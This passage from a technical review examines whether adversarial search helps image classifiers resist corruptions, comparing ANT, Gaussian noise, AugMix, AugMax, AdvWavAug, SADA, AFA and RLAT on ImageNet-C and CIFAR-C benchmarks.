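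These details greatly affect how much Gaussian noise helps. Training another network, InceptionV3, with Gaussian noise raised ImageNet-C accuracy by 3.9 points for Ford and colleagues and by 8.6 for Rusak and colleagues. Ford and colleagues trained from scratch, added noise to every image and varied its strength. Compared with this weaker baseline, an adversary would have looked far more useful than it is.

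Kireev and colleagues point out that Rusak and colleagues chose their settings using the test corruptions. This favours both Gaussian noise and ANT 1x1, since the size of ANT 1x1's noise comes from the best Gaussian strength.

### Results on ImageNet-C

The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy in percent. The last column leaves out Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. "Stylised" means that training included images repainted in the style of artworks.

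| Training | Clean images | ImageNet-C | Without the noise group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, five strengths | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| ANT 1x1 | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| ANT 3x3 | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Stylised | 74.6 | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| Gaussian noise and stylised | not given | about 51.7 | about 50.5 |
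| ANT 3x3 and stylised | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |

Tuned Gaussian noise raises accuracy on the full benchmark by 10.2 points, which is most of the 11.9-point gain from ANT 1x1. On corruptions other than noise, Gaussian training gains 4.8 points and ANT 1x1 gains 5.4, so the adversary adds 0.6 points. ANT 3x3 scores 0.1 points below Gaussian training on these corruptions.

Even the 0.6-point lead may be partly luck. Rusak and colleagues also trained ANT 1x1 with generators of four other depths. From the smallest generator to the largest, accuracy outside the noise group was 46.6%, 47.2%, 47.2%, 47.7% and 47.0%. The default generator scored highest, but the average of the five is 47.1%, the same as for Gaussian noise. They report no repeated training runs for these scores. On the full benchmark, all five generators beat Gaussian noise, although the smallest did so by only 0.1 points.

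That smallest generator has 12 weights. If its single layer is linear, like the last layer of the default generator, it can only shift the average colour and correlate the colour channels, so its noise is still Gaussian. Training against it brought no clear benefit over ordinary Gaussian noise, so any gain from ANT seems to require non-Gaussian noise.

ANT's advantage over Gaussian training is clearer on noise corruptions. ANT 1x1 averages about 65% on the three noise types and Gaussian training 59%, which accounts for about 1.2 points of ANT's 1.7-point lead on the full benchmark. But training with random noise of five strengths also averages about 65% on these types. It does worse on the other corruptions, perhaps partly because all five strengths are below 0.5.

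Stylised images show the same pattern. Combining them with ANT 3x3 gives the best result, 52.6%. Outside the noise group, this combination and stylised images with plain Gaussian noise both average about 50.5%, based on rounded scores for each corruption. The ANT combination's lead of about 0.9 points on the full benchmark therefore comes from the noise group. On MNIST-C, a similar benchmark of corrupted handwritten digits, Gaussian training and ANT 1x1 tied at 92.4%.

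The adversary makes a much bigger difference to robustness against worst-case noise. Learned noise needed a median size of 95.4 to fool the network after ANT 1x1 training, compared with 31.8 after Gaussian training. ANT also raised the median for ordinary Gaussian noise from 74.8 to 136.7. The 74.8 is surprising, because the Gaussian-trained network had seen Gaussian noise with an average size of 135 during training.

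Overfitting to one noise strength is a likely explanation. Kireev and colleagues trained on ImageNet-100 with Gaussian noise on half of the images, and found that the loss still peaked at a standard deviation of about 0.2, which corresponds to a size of about 78 before clipping. The test increases the noise until the first mistake, so it would detect a weak spot at that strength even in a network that classifies images correctly under stronger noise. ANT's noise also has a fixed size, but ANT seems to avoid this weak spot, perhaps because its noise distribution keeps changing.

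### What replay suggests about diversity and hardness

Without replay, ANT 1x1 drops from 51.1% to 48.9% on ImageNet-C and from 47.7% to 46.5% outside the noise group. Both scores are below those of plain Gaussian noise (49.4% and 47.1%), so the adversary doesn't help without replay.

Replay improved the result even though it replaced some of the hardest noise with easier noise, so harder noise is not always better to train on. Noise from the old generators is usually easier for the classifier than noise from the current one because the classifier has already trained against it. Replay presumably helped because the classifier saw a greater variety of noise in each batch.

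Rusak and colleagues also trained a classifier on noise drawn at random from the learned distributions. They describe this test only briefly, but it seems that the generator and classifier were no longer trained against each other. The classifier reached 51.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C and 47.3% on its non-noise corruptions, so almost all of ANT's gain remained. The search may therefore help mainly by collecting varied noise distributions, which need not be the worst ones for the network being trained.

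A toy experiment by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suggests why variety matters so much. They trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the training mixture contained almost no impulse noise. A network can evidently learn from rare examples, so a broad random augmentation doesn't have to produce each useful alteration often.

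Hardness may still matter, because all the distributions in these tests came from a search. Generators with random weights, replaced as often as ANT's and scaled to the same size, would provide variety without a search. If they performed as well as ANT, the adversary would be unnecessary for this purpose.

### Training on noise that is in the test set

Because of this overlap, Rusak and colleagues put the full ImageNet-C scores of Gaussian training and ANT 1x1 in brackets. They left ANT 3x3's score unbracketed, arguing that its correlated noise is different enough from the test noise, but Kireev and colleagues disagree. The generator adds its Gaussian input to its output, and replay brings back earlier generators, so some Gaussian noise remains in the training images. ANT 3x3 also reaches 64% to 65% accuracy on the three noise types, compared with 24% to 29% for standard training, which suggests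 that its noise closely resembles the test noise.

Training on either Gaussian or speckle noise helps with all three noise types, so leaving only Gaussian noise out of the test wouldn't solve the problem. Some of the 12 corruptions outside the noise group also resemble noise more than others do. Mintun and colleagues found that glass blur behaves more like noise than like blur, probably because it shuffles pixels at random. Glass blur, pixelation, JPEG compression and defocus blur, which all disturb or remove fine detail, account for about two thirds of Gaussian training's gain outside the noise group. Accuracy on contrast and brightness didn't change, and accuracy on fog fell by about two points.

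ANT 3x3 improved accuracy on snow from 35% with Gaussian training to 39%, which fits the idea that correlated noise resembles snowflakes. But it was about three points worse on defocus blur and four on zoom blur.

Mintun and colleagues tested ANT 3x3 on ImageNet-C-bar, a set of corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. They selected the ten most dissimilar of 30 new corruptions and set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C.

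| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| ANT 3x3 | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |

ANT's lead over standard training shrinks from 9.3 points to 3.8 on the ten corruptions selected by Mintun and colleagues. Most of the remaining lead comes from blue noise, where ANT reduces error from 68.6% to 35.8%. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that blue noise resembles impulse noise and that their selection may have failed to exclude it. On the other nine corruptions, ANT improves the average by only 0.6 points, while AugMix improves it by 3.0. ANT is worse than standard training on smoother patterns such as brown noise and plasma noise, and on a checkerboard that hides parts of the image.

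The ANT network came from Rusak and colleagues and had different training settings, so small differences in this table are unreliable. ANT's gains are still clearly narrow. Learning the noise distribution seems to have helped more than restricting Gaussian noise to patches, but ANT did not generalise as well as AugMix's random mixture of colour and geometric changes.

### Comparisons with AugMix and AugMax

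On ImageNet-C, ANT 1x1 leads AugMix by 2.8 points over all 15 corruptions, but this lead comes entirely from the noise group. On the other corruptions, ANT trails by 2.7 points, and AugMix is much better on motion blur (54% against 43%) and contrast (51% against 43%).

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the noise group from Tiny ImageNet-C. For a ResNet-18, they report an mCE of 85.70 with ANT, 82.54 with AugMix and 80.29 with AugMax, on a scale where standard training scores 100. Corruption accuracy was 35.3% with ANT, 37.6% with AugMix and 38.7% with AugMax, compared with 24.4% with standard training. ANT therefore helps considerably with corruptions other than noise, but less than either mixing method. Wang and colleagues did not test tuned Gaussian noise, so the experiment doesn't show how much of ANT's gain needed an adversary. AugMax's scores also benefit from its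 special normalisation layers.

Kireev and colleagues included Gaussian noise in their comparison on ImageNet-100-C, which has all 15 corruptions. They used a ResNet-18.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix without consistency loss | 86.7% | 52.3% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| ANT 3x3 | 85.9% | 57.7% |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 88.4% | 59.3% |

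ANT beats random noise here by 2.5 points, its largest lead in any of these comparisons. The lead grows from 0.4 points at the mildest severity to 4.5 at the highest. But Kireev and colleagues trained the Gaussian network from scratch and fine-tuned the ANT network from one already trained on clean images. Rusak and colleagues found that fine-tuning works better than training from scratch for Gaussian noise, so this difference in training may explain part of the gap. The Gaussian network's lower accuracy on clean images is consistent with this.

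The consistency loss matters more than the adversary in this table. Adding it to AugMix raises corruption accuracy by 7.0 points, which moves AugMix from well behind ANT to slightly ahead. This happens even though ANT trains on noise that resembles part of the test. ANT has no consistency loss, and the comparison would be more informative if one were added to both ANT and Gaussian training.

### Better random noise

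Methods that train with random noise have also continued to improve. Wiemann and colleagues train on clean images for five epochs, add Gaussian or impulse noise to every image for one epoch, and repeat. During each noisy epoch, they scale the weight updates to 0.4 times the size of those in the last clean epoch. The method needs no generator and no extra passes through the network.

On CIFAR-100-C without the noise group, Gaussian noise on this schedule lowered a Wide ResNet's error from 47.1% to 43.2%. Adding it to AugMix lowered the error from 34.6% to 33.9%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, impulse noise improved AugMix's score on corruptions outside the noise group by 1.3 points. These are averages over five training runs, and clean accuracy also rose slightly. The ImageNet-C scores use a different scale from ANT's, and the comparisons include neither ANT nor batches that mix clean and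 noisy images. The results show that the timing of random noise can matter, so a new test of learned noise should tune the random baseline's schedule as well as its strength.

The scores from 2021 are also no longer close to the best. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reached 50.86% on the full Tiny ImageNet-C with stylised and computer-generated training images, compared with 38.67% for AugMax. The extra training images make the comparison unequal, but ANT also had its best ImageNet-C result with stylised images. In that setting, plain Gaussian noise did just as well as ANT on corruptions outside the noise group.

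## Do Fourier-domain perturbations need an adversarial search?

Gaussian noise changes all the spatial frequencies of an image by about the same amount. Other methods choose which frequencies to change and how strongly. Some search for the most harmful change, while Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA) chooses at random and scores about as well as AugMax.

### Images as sums of waves

A Fourier transform rewrites each colour channel of an image as a sum of waves, which look like evenly spaced light and dark stripes. Low-frequency waves have a few broad stripes and make up large areas of light and shade, such as a sky. High-frequency waves have many narrow stripes and make up fine texture, sharp edges and grain. With $x_{a,b}$ for the pixel in row $a$ and column $b$ of a channel that is $H$ pixels high and $W$ wide, the transform gives one complex number for each frequency $(u,v)$:

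$$F(u,v) = \sum_{a,b} x_{a,b}\,\big(\cos\theta_{a,b} - i\sin\theta_{a,b}\big), \qquad \theta_{a,b} = 2\pi\Big(\frac{ua}{H} + \frac{vb}{W}\Big)$$

The magnitude of $F(u,v)$ is the wave's amplitude, or strength, and its angle is the wave's phase, which fixes the position of the stripes. All the waves add up to the original image. Phases carry most of the information about shapes, so a moderate change to the amplitudes alters an image's style but usually leaves its objects recognisable.

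A Fourier-basis perturbation adds a single wave to an image. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used such waves to test networks. With $U_{i,j}$ for the wave at frequency $(i,j)$, scaled to a total size of 1, the altered channel is

$$\tilde{x} = x + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $r$ is randomly 1 or −1 and $v$ sets the strength. On CIFAR-10 they used $v = 4$. Spread over 1,024 pixels, this is a typical change of $4/\sqrt{1024} = 0.125$ per pixel on a 0–1 scale, and about 0.18 at the peaks. A person can see the stripes but can still recognise the object.

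### Mapping errors by frequency

To map a network's errors, Yin and colleagues add the same wave to many test images and plot the error rate as one point on a map. They repeat this for every frequency, placing the lowest at the centre of the map. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise augmentation and adversarial training made networks much more robust at high frequencies, but less robust at the lowest.

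This helps explain why both methods improve accuracy on noise and many blurs but lower it on fog and contrast. Noise has much of its energy in high frequencies, which many blurs remove or change, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies. Yin and colleagues conclude that training needs a wide variety of alterations, because focusing on some frequencies can make a network worse at others.

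The error maps don't always predict how a network will handle a real corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy on actual fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest, possibly because the waves in fog combine into smooth patches, while those in the noise combined randomly. An adversary that targets the weak spots on an error map may therefore reduce the errors on the map without improving accuracy on real corruptions.

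### Searching over wavelet coefficients

*Improving Model Generalization by On-manifold Adversarial Augmentation in the Frequency Domain* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) searches over wavelets instead of Fourier waves. A wavelet is a short ripple at one place in the image, whereas a Fourier wave covers the whole image. The paper's method, AdvWavAug, splits an image into six bands of detail, from fine to coarse, and a remainder that holds the broadest shapes. Each band consists of coefficients that measure how much of each wavelet the image contains.

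The adversary multiplies the coefficients instead of adding to them. With $W$ for the wavelet transform, $z = W(x)$ for the coefficients and $\odot$ for multiplication coefficient by coefficient, it looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f_\theta(W^{-1}(z\odot(1+\delta))),\, y\big)$$

A multiplier of 1.1 raises a coefficient of 0.20 to 0.22. A coefficient of zero stays at zero whatever the multiplier, so the search can strengthen or weaken existing detail but can't add grain to a smooth sky.

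The search takes a single gradient step, so in practice the step size limits the size of the perturbation. The default step size is 0.30 for the finest band, 0.05 for the next and 0.015 for the coarsest. Liu and colleagues tried six sets of step sizes, and this one gave the highest accuracy on clean images. The network then trains on clean and altered images, with separate normalisation layers for each, as in AdvProp, the pixel-attack method of Xie and colleagues.

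Liu and colleagues justify the method by proving that the worst-case loss over the coefficients is an upper bound on the test loss if test images differ from training images only in ways that the coefficients can express. This assumption fails for noise, which adds detail where the original image had none. As with AdversarialAugment, reducing this bound also doesn't guarantee a lower test error.

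The table gives mCE on ImageNet-C. Swin networks are transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another.

| Network | Standard | Very weak Gaussian noise | Pixel attack | AdvWavAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 75.7 | 69.9 | 69.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 70.8 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 63.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 62.3 | 63.2 |
| Swin-Tiny | 67.0 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 56.1 |
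| Swin-Small | 61.1 | 58.2 | 56.9 | 48.9 |

AdvWavAug does much better than standard training on every network. It performs about as well as the pixel attack on the ResNets, but its mCE is 5.8 and 8.0 points lower on the Swin networks. The kind of change the adversary can make seems to matter a good deal, at least for transformers.

The table is much weaker evidence on whether the search is necessary. Its only random method is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale. The noisy images are therefore almost identical to the clean ones, yet mCE fell by 1.4 to 3.8 points. Some of that improvement probably comes from training on every image twice with separate normalisation, which AdvWavAug also does. A fairer control would multiply the wavelet coefficients by random numbers, making the changes as visible as the adversarial ones.

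AugMix, which uses no search, did better than AdvWavAug on a ResNet-50, with an mCE of 65.3. Combining the two lowered this to 63.3. Liu and colleagues took the AugMix score from earlier work instead of training that network, so differences in training may explain part of the two-point gain. Nearly two thirds of the gain came from the three noise types, which AugMix deliberately avoids in training. The average gain on the other 12 corruptions was about one point.

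In the same comparison, Liu and colleagues give AdvWavAug alone an mCE of 68.0 instead of 69.0. The scores they list for it on all 15 corruptions are identical to those of a version that also trained on pixel attacks, so 69.0 appears to be the correct figure.

The gains on transformers also hold with longer training. With the standard Swin training schedule, AdvWavAug lowered mCE from 62.0 to 53.2 for Swin-Tiny and from 54.5 to 44.9 for the larger Swin-Base. On large vision transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, the gain shrank from 4.7 points for the smallest network to 1.2 for the largest. None of these experiments compares AdvWavAug with random wavelet perturbations.

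### Searching over Fourier amplitudes

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2022), in *When Neural Networks Fail to Generalize?*, search over Fourier amplitudes and keep the phases fixed. Their method, spectral adversarial data augmentation (SADA), works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network and map its errors by frequency. The test waves are stronger at frequencies that are strong in the training images, so the map gives more weight to low frequencies than Yin and colleagues' version does.
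2. Change every amplitude of a training image by a random amount of up to 20%.
3. Raise or lower each amplitude by up to 8%, whichever increases the loss. The change is smaller at frequencies where the map shows few errors.
4. Rebuild the image with its original phases. Stop if the network now misclassifies it, and otherwise repeat step 3, up to five times.

An amplitude that starts 20% above its original value and rises by 8% five times ends up 76% above the original. In the other direction, it can end up 47% below. The network also trains with a consistency loss, as in AugMix.

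On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, replacing two of AugMix's three altered images with SADA images raised accuracy from 75.28% to 77.83%, averaged over three training runs. Replacing all three gave 77.33%, so the random images still seem useful. These scores give the noise group a quarter of the weight instead of the usual fifth. With two images replaced, accuracy rose by 7.0 points on noise, 2.2 on digital corruptions, 0.6 on weather and 0.3 on blur. As with AdvWavAug, much of the gain over AugMix came from corruptions that AugMix's operations don't cover.

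Zhang and colleagues tested a random control for SADA. When they replaced the search with random changes of up to 20% to the amplitudes, the networks generalised less well to new domains (images of a different kind, such as sketches instead of photographs). The random changes were smaller than those available to the search, so the search's advantage may come partly from the size of its changes rather than their direction. But stronger random changes might not have closed the gap. When Zhang and colleagues increased the random starting change in SADA itself, performance fell once the change exceeded about 30%. These results suggest that the search may be useful for generalising to new domains, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test the control on CIFAR-10-C.

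The random changes follow *FourierMix*, an augmentation from *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) that changes images in the frequency domain to cover a broad range of frequencies. It was designed to improve certified accuracy on corrupted images, so its results don't show which approach gives better ordinary accuracy.

Later searches over amplitudes mostly address changes of domain. *Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation* (2023) trains artificial amplitudes adversarially and combines them with the phases of real images. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) searches over the mean and spread of the low-frequency amplitudes, rather than over each amplitude separately, to stop networks from relying on a few frequencies that happen to identify a class in the training set.

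*D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) falls between random and worst-case augmentation. It blends the amplitudes of a training image with those of an image from the target domain, taking more from the target image at frequencies where the loss is more sensitive to amplitude. A frequency of average sensitivity gets an even blend, while one that is a standard deviation more sensitive takes about 73% of its amplitude from the target image. The blending does not depend on whether raising or lowering an amplitude would increase the loss, so the method targets sensitive frequencies without searching for the worst change. It also needs unlabelled images from the target domain, which would defeat the purpose of a test on unknown corruptions. Wang and colleagues tested it on seven datasets, including wildlife photographs and tumour images, but not on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C.

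### AFA adds random waves

AFA, by Vaish and colleagues, avoids the search altogether. For each colour channel, it draws a random frequency, direction and strength, adds the resulting wave and clips any pixel that leaves the valid range:

$$x^a_c = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_c + \sigma_c A_{f_c,\omega_c}\big), \qquad c \in \{R, G, B\}$$

Here $A_{f,\omega}$ is a wave with frequency $f$, direction $\omega$ and $\ell_2$ norm 1, and $\sigma_c$ is its strength, drawn from an exponential distribution. With a mean of 10, half of the waves have a strength below 7, and one in ten exceeds 23. A strength of 10 typically changes each pixel by about 0.045 on a 224 by 224 image, and by seven times as much on a 32 by 32 image. Mean strengths of 10 to 15 gave the largest gains in robustness, but the exact value made little difference.

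Each training image appears in two versions. One is clean or altered by another method such as AugMix, and passes through the main normalisation layers. The other has the added waves and passes through a second, auxiliary set. The loss is the average of the two classification losses:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(f_\theta(x'), y) + L(f^{\text{aux}}_\theta(x^a), y)\big]$$

where $x'$ is the first version. The ResNets use AugMax's DuBIN layers, and only the main set is active at test time.

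Vaish and colleagues call the wave images adversarial, based on a comparison with pixel attacks. They altered three ImageNet photographs many times with each method and plotted how a standard network represented the results. The wave images spread out much like the attacked ones and unlike images from ordinary augmentations. This comparison shows that the waves are disruptive, but not that they are the worst case.

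### AFA compared with AugMax

The table gives results for a ResNet-18. The first three columns are corruption accuracy, and the last is mCE.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix, consistency loss | 86.48% | 61.61% | 36.30% | 87.1 |
| AugMix and AugMax, consistency loss | 90.36% | 65.75% | 38.67% | 80.6 |
| AugMix and AFA, consistency loss | 89.96% | 65.96% | 38.53% | 80.4 |
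| AugMix and AFA, no consistency loss | 89.81% | 66.69% | 38.67% | 75.0 |

When both methods use the consistency loss, AugMax is ahead by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10-C and AFA by 0.21 points on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, AFA's mCE is 0.2 points lower. Only the CIFAR-10-C gap is clearly larger than the usual variation between training runs. Even that gap may reflect differences in training, because Vaish and colleagues appear to have copied at least some of the AugMax results from the AugMax paper. The 65.75% they report for AugMax on CIFAR-100-C is exactly the score in that paper.

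Random waves can therefore match a mixture of ordinary operations chosen by search. But the two methods make different kinds of changes to images, so this doesn't show that searching is useless. Searching for waves might work better than choosing them at random, just as AugMax did better than AugMix when both used DuBIN.

AFA's best mCE, 75.0, is 5.6 points better than AugMax's 80.6, but the AFA network trained without the consistency loss and the AugMax network trained with it. Removing this loss from AFA, with the same random waves, lowered mCE by 5.4 points and raised clean accuracy from 65.0% to 68.1%. Vaish and colleagues don't report AugMix or AugMax without the loss for this network on ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the waves.

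The consistency loss seems to have been too strong for this small network. AugMix with the loss did worse than standard training, scoring 87.1 instead of 84.7, and its clean accuracy was 65.2% instead of 68.9%. With a ResNet-50, however, the loss improved the score of AugMix with AFA from 64.7 to 62.9. The larger network may have enough capacity to satisfy the extra constraint.

This also makes AugMix a weak baseline. The AugMax paper reports an mCE of 83.08 for AugMix with the same type of network, about four points better than the 87.1 here. AugMax leads AugMix by 0.52 points in that paper and by 6.5 in this comparison, so most of the larger lead probably comes from how the baseline was trained. The weak baseline also inflates AFA's lead over AugMix, which is 6.7 points here but would be only 2.7 against the AugMax paper's figure, although scores from different training set-ups are not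 strictly comparable.

### How much do the separate layers contribute?

Vaish and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s on wave images without the auxiliary components. The table gives corruption accuracy, with no other augmentation.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.67% | 48.30% | 23.91% | 32.9% |
| Waves, main layers only | 83.25% | 58.70% | 28.87% | 33.3% |
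| Waves, auxiliary layers and second loss | 88.22% | 62.53% | 33.35% | 35.9% |

On CIFAR-10-C, waves without the auxiliary components give about two thirds of the gain. On ImageNet-C they give almost none, and clean accuracy falls from 68.9% to 66.7%, compared with 68.2% when the auxiliary components are included.

But the comparison changes the training images as well as the layers. Without the auxiliary components, the network trains only on images with waves, while the full method also trains on clean ones. Clean images can help without any special layers, as they did when Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise to only half of the images. Training a network with ordinary normalisation on an even mix of clean and wave images would show whether AFA needs the separate layers or mainly the clean images.

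Results on a transformer suggest that waves can help without separate normalisation. The compact convolutional transformer (CCT) has no batch normalisation, so AFA adds only the wave images and the second loss. The next table gives mCE on ImageNet-C before and after adding AFA. TrivialAugment and PRIME are newer random augmentations.

| Other augmentation | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | CCT |
|---|---|---|---|
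| None | 84.7 → 81.0 | 76.7 → 68.0 | 70.7 → 61.0 |
| AugMix | 87.1 → 80.4 | 72.0 → 62.9 | 66.8 → 55.6 |
| TrivialAugment | 80.1 → 74.7 | 71.7 → 63.1 | 63.2 → 56.0 |
| PRIME | 72.0 → 67.8 | 64.9 → 59.2 | 58.6 → 52.8 |

AFA improves every combination. CCT gains more than either ResNet in every row except TrivialAugment's, where the ResNet-50 gains the most. CCT's gains can't come from DuBIN, but they could come partly from training on two versions of an image in each step, where the baseline uses one. Vaish and colleagues mention that an AugMix ResNet-50 trained for 180 epochs did better on most corruptions than AugMix with AFA did after 90 epochs, which they attribute to the longer training.

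AFA's gains are smaller when the other augmentation is already strong. On CIFAR-10-C, AFA raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 73.67% to 88.22% with no other augmentation, but only from 89.81% to 90.64% with PRIME. On CIFAR-100-C, it made almost no difference to a CCT trained with PRIME (67.92% and 67.89%).

When AFA is the only augmentation, adding a consistency loss brought no clear improvement, unlike with AugMix and AugMax, and slightly reduced robustness on CIFAR-100-C. The second classification loss may already have much of the same effect, since it trains the model to classify the altered image correctly.

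### Random waves inside AugMix

Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, tested random waves with fewer other changes. They added a random wave to the list of operations that AugMix can draw, and left the network, the training and the consistency loss unchanged. They used no adversary, second classification loss or special normalisation. The scores are average errors over four training runs of a Wide ResNet.

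| Operations in AugMix | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no AugMix | 27.0% | 53.6% |
| Waves only | 18.1% | 46.4% |
| Geometric only | 15.2% | 42.0% |
| Geometric and waves | 11.6% | 38.6% |
| Usual AugMix operations | 10.9% | 36.3% |
| Usual operations and waves | 9.9% | 34.8% |

Adding waves to ordinary AugMix lowers its error by 1.0 and 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10-C, this is about the same as the 0.93-point reduction from AugMax's search when both methods used DuBIN. Having more operations doesn't alone explain the gain, because adding brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness changes instead left the CIFAR-10-C error at 10.9%, even though these overlap with the test corruptions.

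As with the methods that use an adversarial search, the largest gains came on some noise and digital corruptions, where accuracy on CIFAR-100-C rose by more than ten points at the highest severity. Accuracy on contrast and impulse noise fell. Random waves thus seem to correct many of the same weaknesses in AugMix as AdvWavAug and SADA do.

Soklaski and colleagues also measured how much an adversary could gain by choosing the wave. They added every possible wave to the CIFAR-10 test images, one at a time, and recorded the average error and the error for the worst wave.

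| Training | Size 1: average (worst) | Size 2: average (worst) | Size 4: average (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% (83%) | 46% (88%) | 68% (90%) |
| AugMix | 12% (38%) | 28% (83%) | 53% (90%) |
| AugMix with waves | 6% (8%) | 9% (15%) | 19% (44%) |

Training used random waves of size 2 at most. Within that range, it left little for an adversary to exploit, since even the worst wave of size 1 raised error only to 8%, from 5.2% on clean images. At size 4, the worst wave was still much more harmful than the average one, so a search might help more there, though training on stronger random waves might work too.

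Random training probably works so well here because there are few waves to cover. A 32 by 32 channel has at most 544 different waves, ignoring strength and phase. If each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gets one wave, a given wave appears about 92 times per epoch on average. A search is most useful for finding rare failures, and no wave is rare under this sampling.

AdvWavAug and SADA change hundreds or thousands of coefficients at once. Random draws cover only a tiny part of that space, so a gradient could be much more useful there. A direct test for single waves would take little compute. It would draw several waves for each image, train on the one with the highest loss, and compare the result with AFA. Vaish and colleagues didn't run this test, so it is unclear whether choosing the waves adversarially would improve corruption accuracy.

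## Does adding small adversarial perturbations to random augmentation help?

The simplest way to combine an adversary with random augmentation is to augment an image at random and then attack the result with small pixel changes. Two tests of this seem to give conflicting results. In the AugMax paper, adding pixel attacks to AugMix lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 62.67% to 51.39%. When Kireev and colleagues added attacks to AugMix, accuracy rose on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-100-C.

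### The size of the attack

The most likely explanation is that the attacks differed in size. The AugMax paper cites the attack of Mądry and colleagues, which usually limits the change to each pixel to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The instructions for the paper's released code don't give an attack size for this baseline, so the figure of 8 is an inference. Kireev and colleagues tried limits from 0.1 to 16 on CIFAR-10 and got the best results with a limit of 1.

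Without AugMix, raising the limit from 1 to 8 lowered their network's CIFAR-10-C accuracy by 8.9 points, not far from the 11.3 points that AugMix lost in the AugMax paper. But at a limit of 8, the network scored less than a point below standard training, so it is not obvious why AugMix should lose so much more.

This is probably because large attacks reduce clean accuracy, which sets a rough ceiling for accuracy on corrupted images. Mądry and colleagues' wide network classified 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly after standard training, but only 87.3% after training against attacks of size 8. Standard training scores about 75% on CIFAR-10-C, far below that ceiling, while AugMix scores 87% to 89%. A large attack would therefore limit AugMix's accuracy even if it made corrupted images as easy to classify as clean ones. The effect may well be stronger on CIFAR-100, which has ten times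 as many classes.

So attack size can explain much of the conflict, but neither group tested this directly by training AugMix with both small and large attacks on the same dataset.

No single perturbation size works best for every corruption. When Kireev and colleagues limited the total ($\ell_2$) size of the change instead, a limit of 0.1 gave the best average accuracy, but accuracy on frost peaked at 0.05 and accuracy on impulse noise at 0.5. Even a limit of 0.01 lowered accuracy on the contrast corruption, from 76.4% to 72.3%.

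### RLAT: attacking the layers as well as the pixels

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much a corruption changes an image. The most severe brightness change in CIFAR-10-C moves the pixels further than the most severe fog does (12.95 against 10.20), yet fog is much harder for a network. LPIPS, a perceptual distance, compares the signals that two images produce inside a neural network:

$$d(x,x')^2 = \sum_l \alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

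Here $\phi_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ and $\alpha_l$ is its weight. By this measure, the fog is 2.5 times as far from the original as the brightness change. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS tracked a standard network's errors better than pixel distance did for every group of corruptions except noise.

An adversary could look for the most harmful image within a given LPIPS distance, but keeping the search inside that limit is slow, because checking the distance means running a network. Relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) avoids this problem. With a single layer, the derivation goes as follows:

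1. Split the classifier into the part up to the chosen layer, $\phi$, and the rest, $h$, so that $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$.
2. Describe a pixel change $\delta$ by its effect on the layer, $\tilde\delta = \phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)$. The perceptual limit is then $\|\tilde\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$.
3. Drop the requirement that some real image must produce $\tilde\delta$, and search over $\tilde\delta$ directly:

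$$\max_{\|\tilde\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),\,y\big)$$

The third step enlarges the set of permitted changes, so the maximum loss cannot fall. It also makes the limit easy to enforce, since a change that is too large only needs scaling down.

With several layers, LPIPS limits the weighted sum of the squared changes, while RLAT gives each layer its own limit $\epsilon_l$, which loosens the constraint further. For example, if two layers have equal weights and the overall limit is 1, LPIPS allows changes of 0.6 and 0.8, while RLAT allows a change of 1 in both layers.

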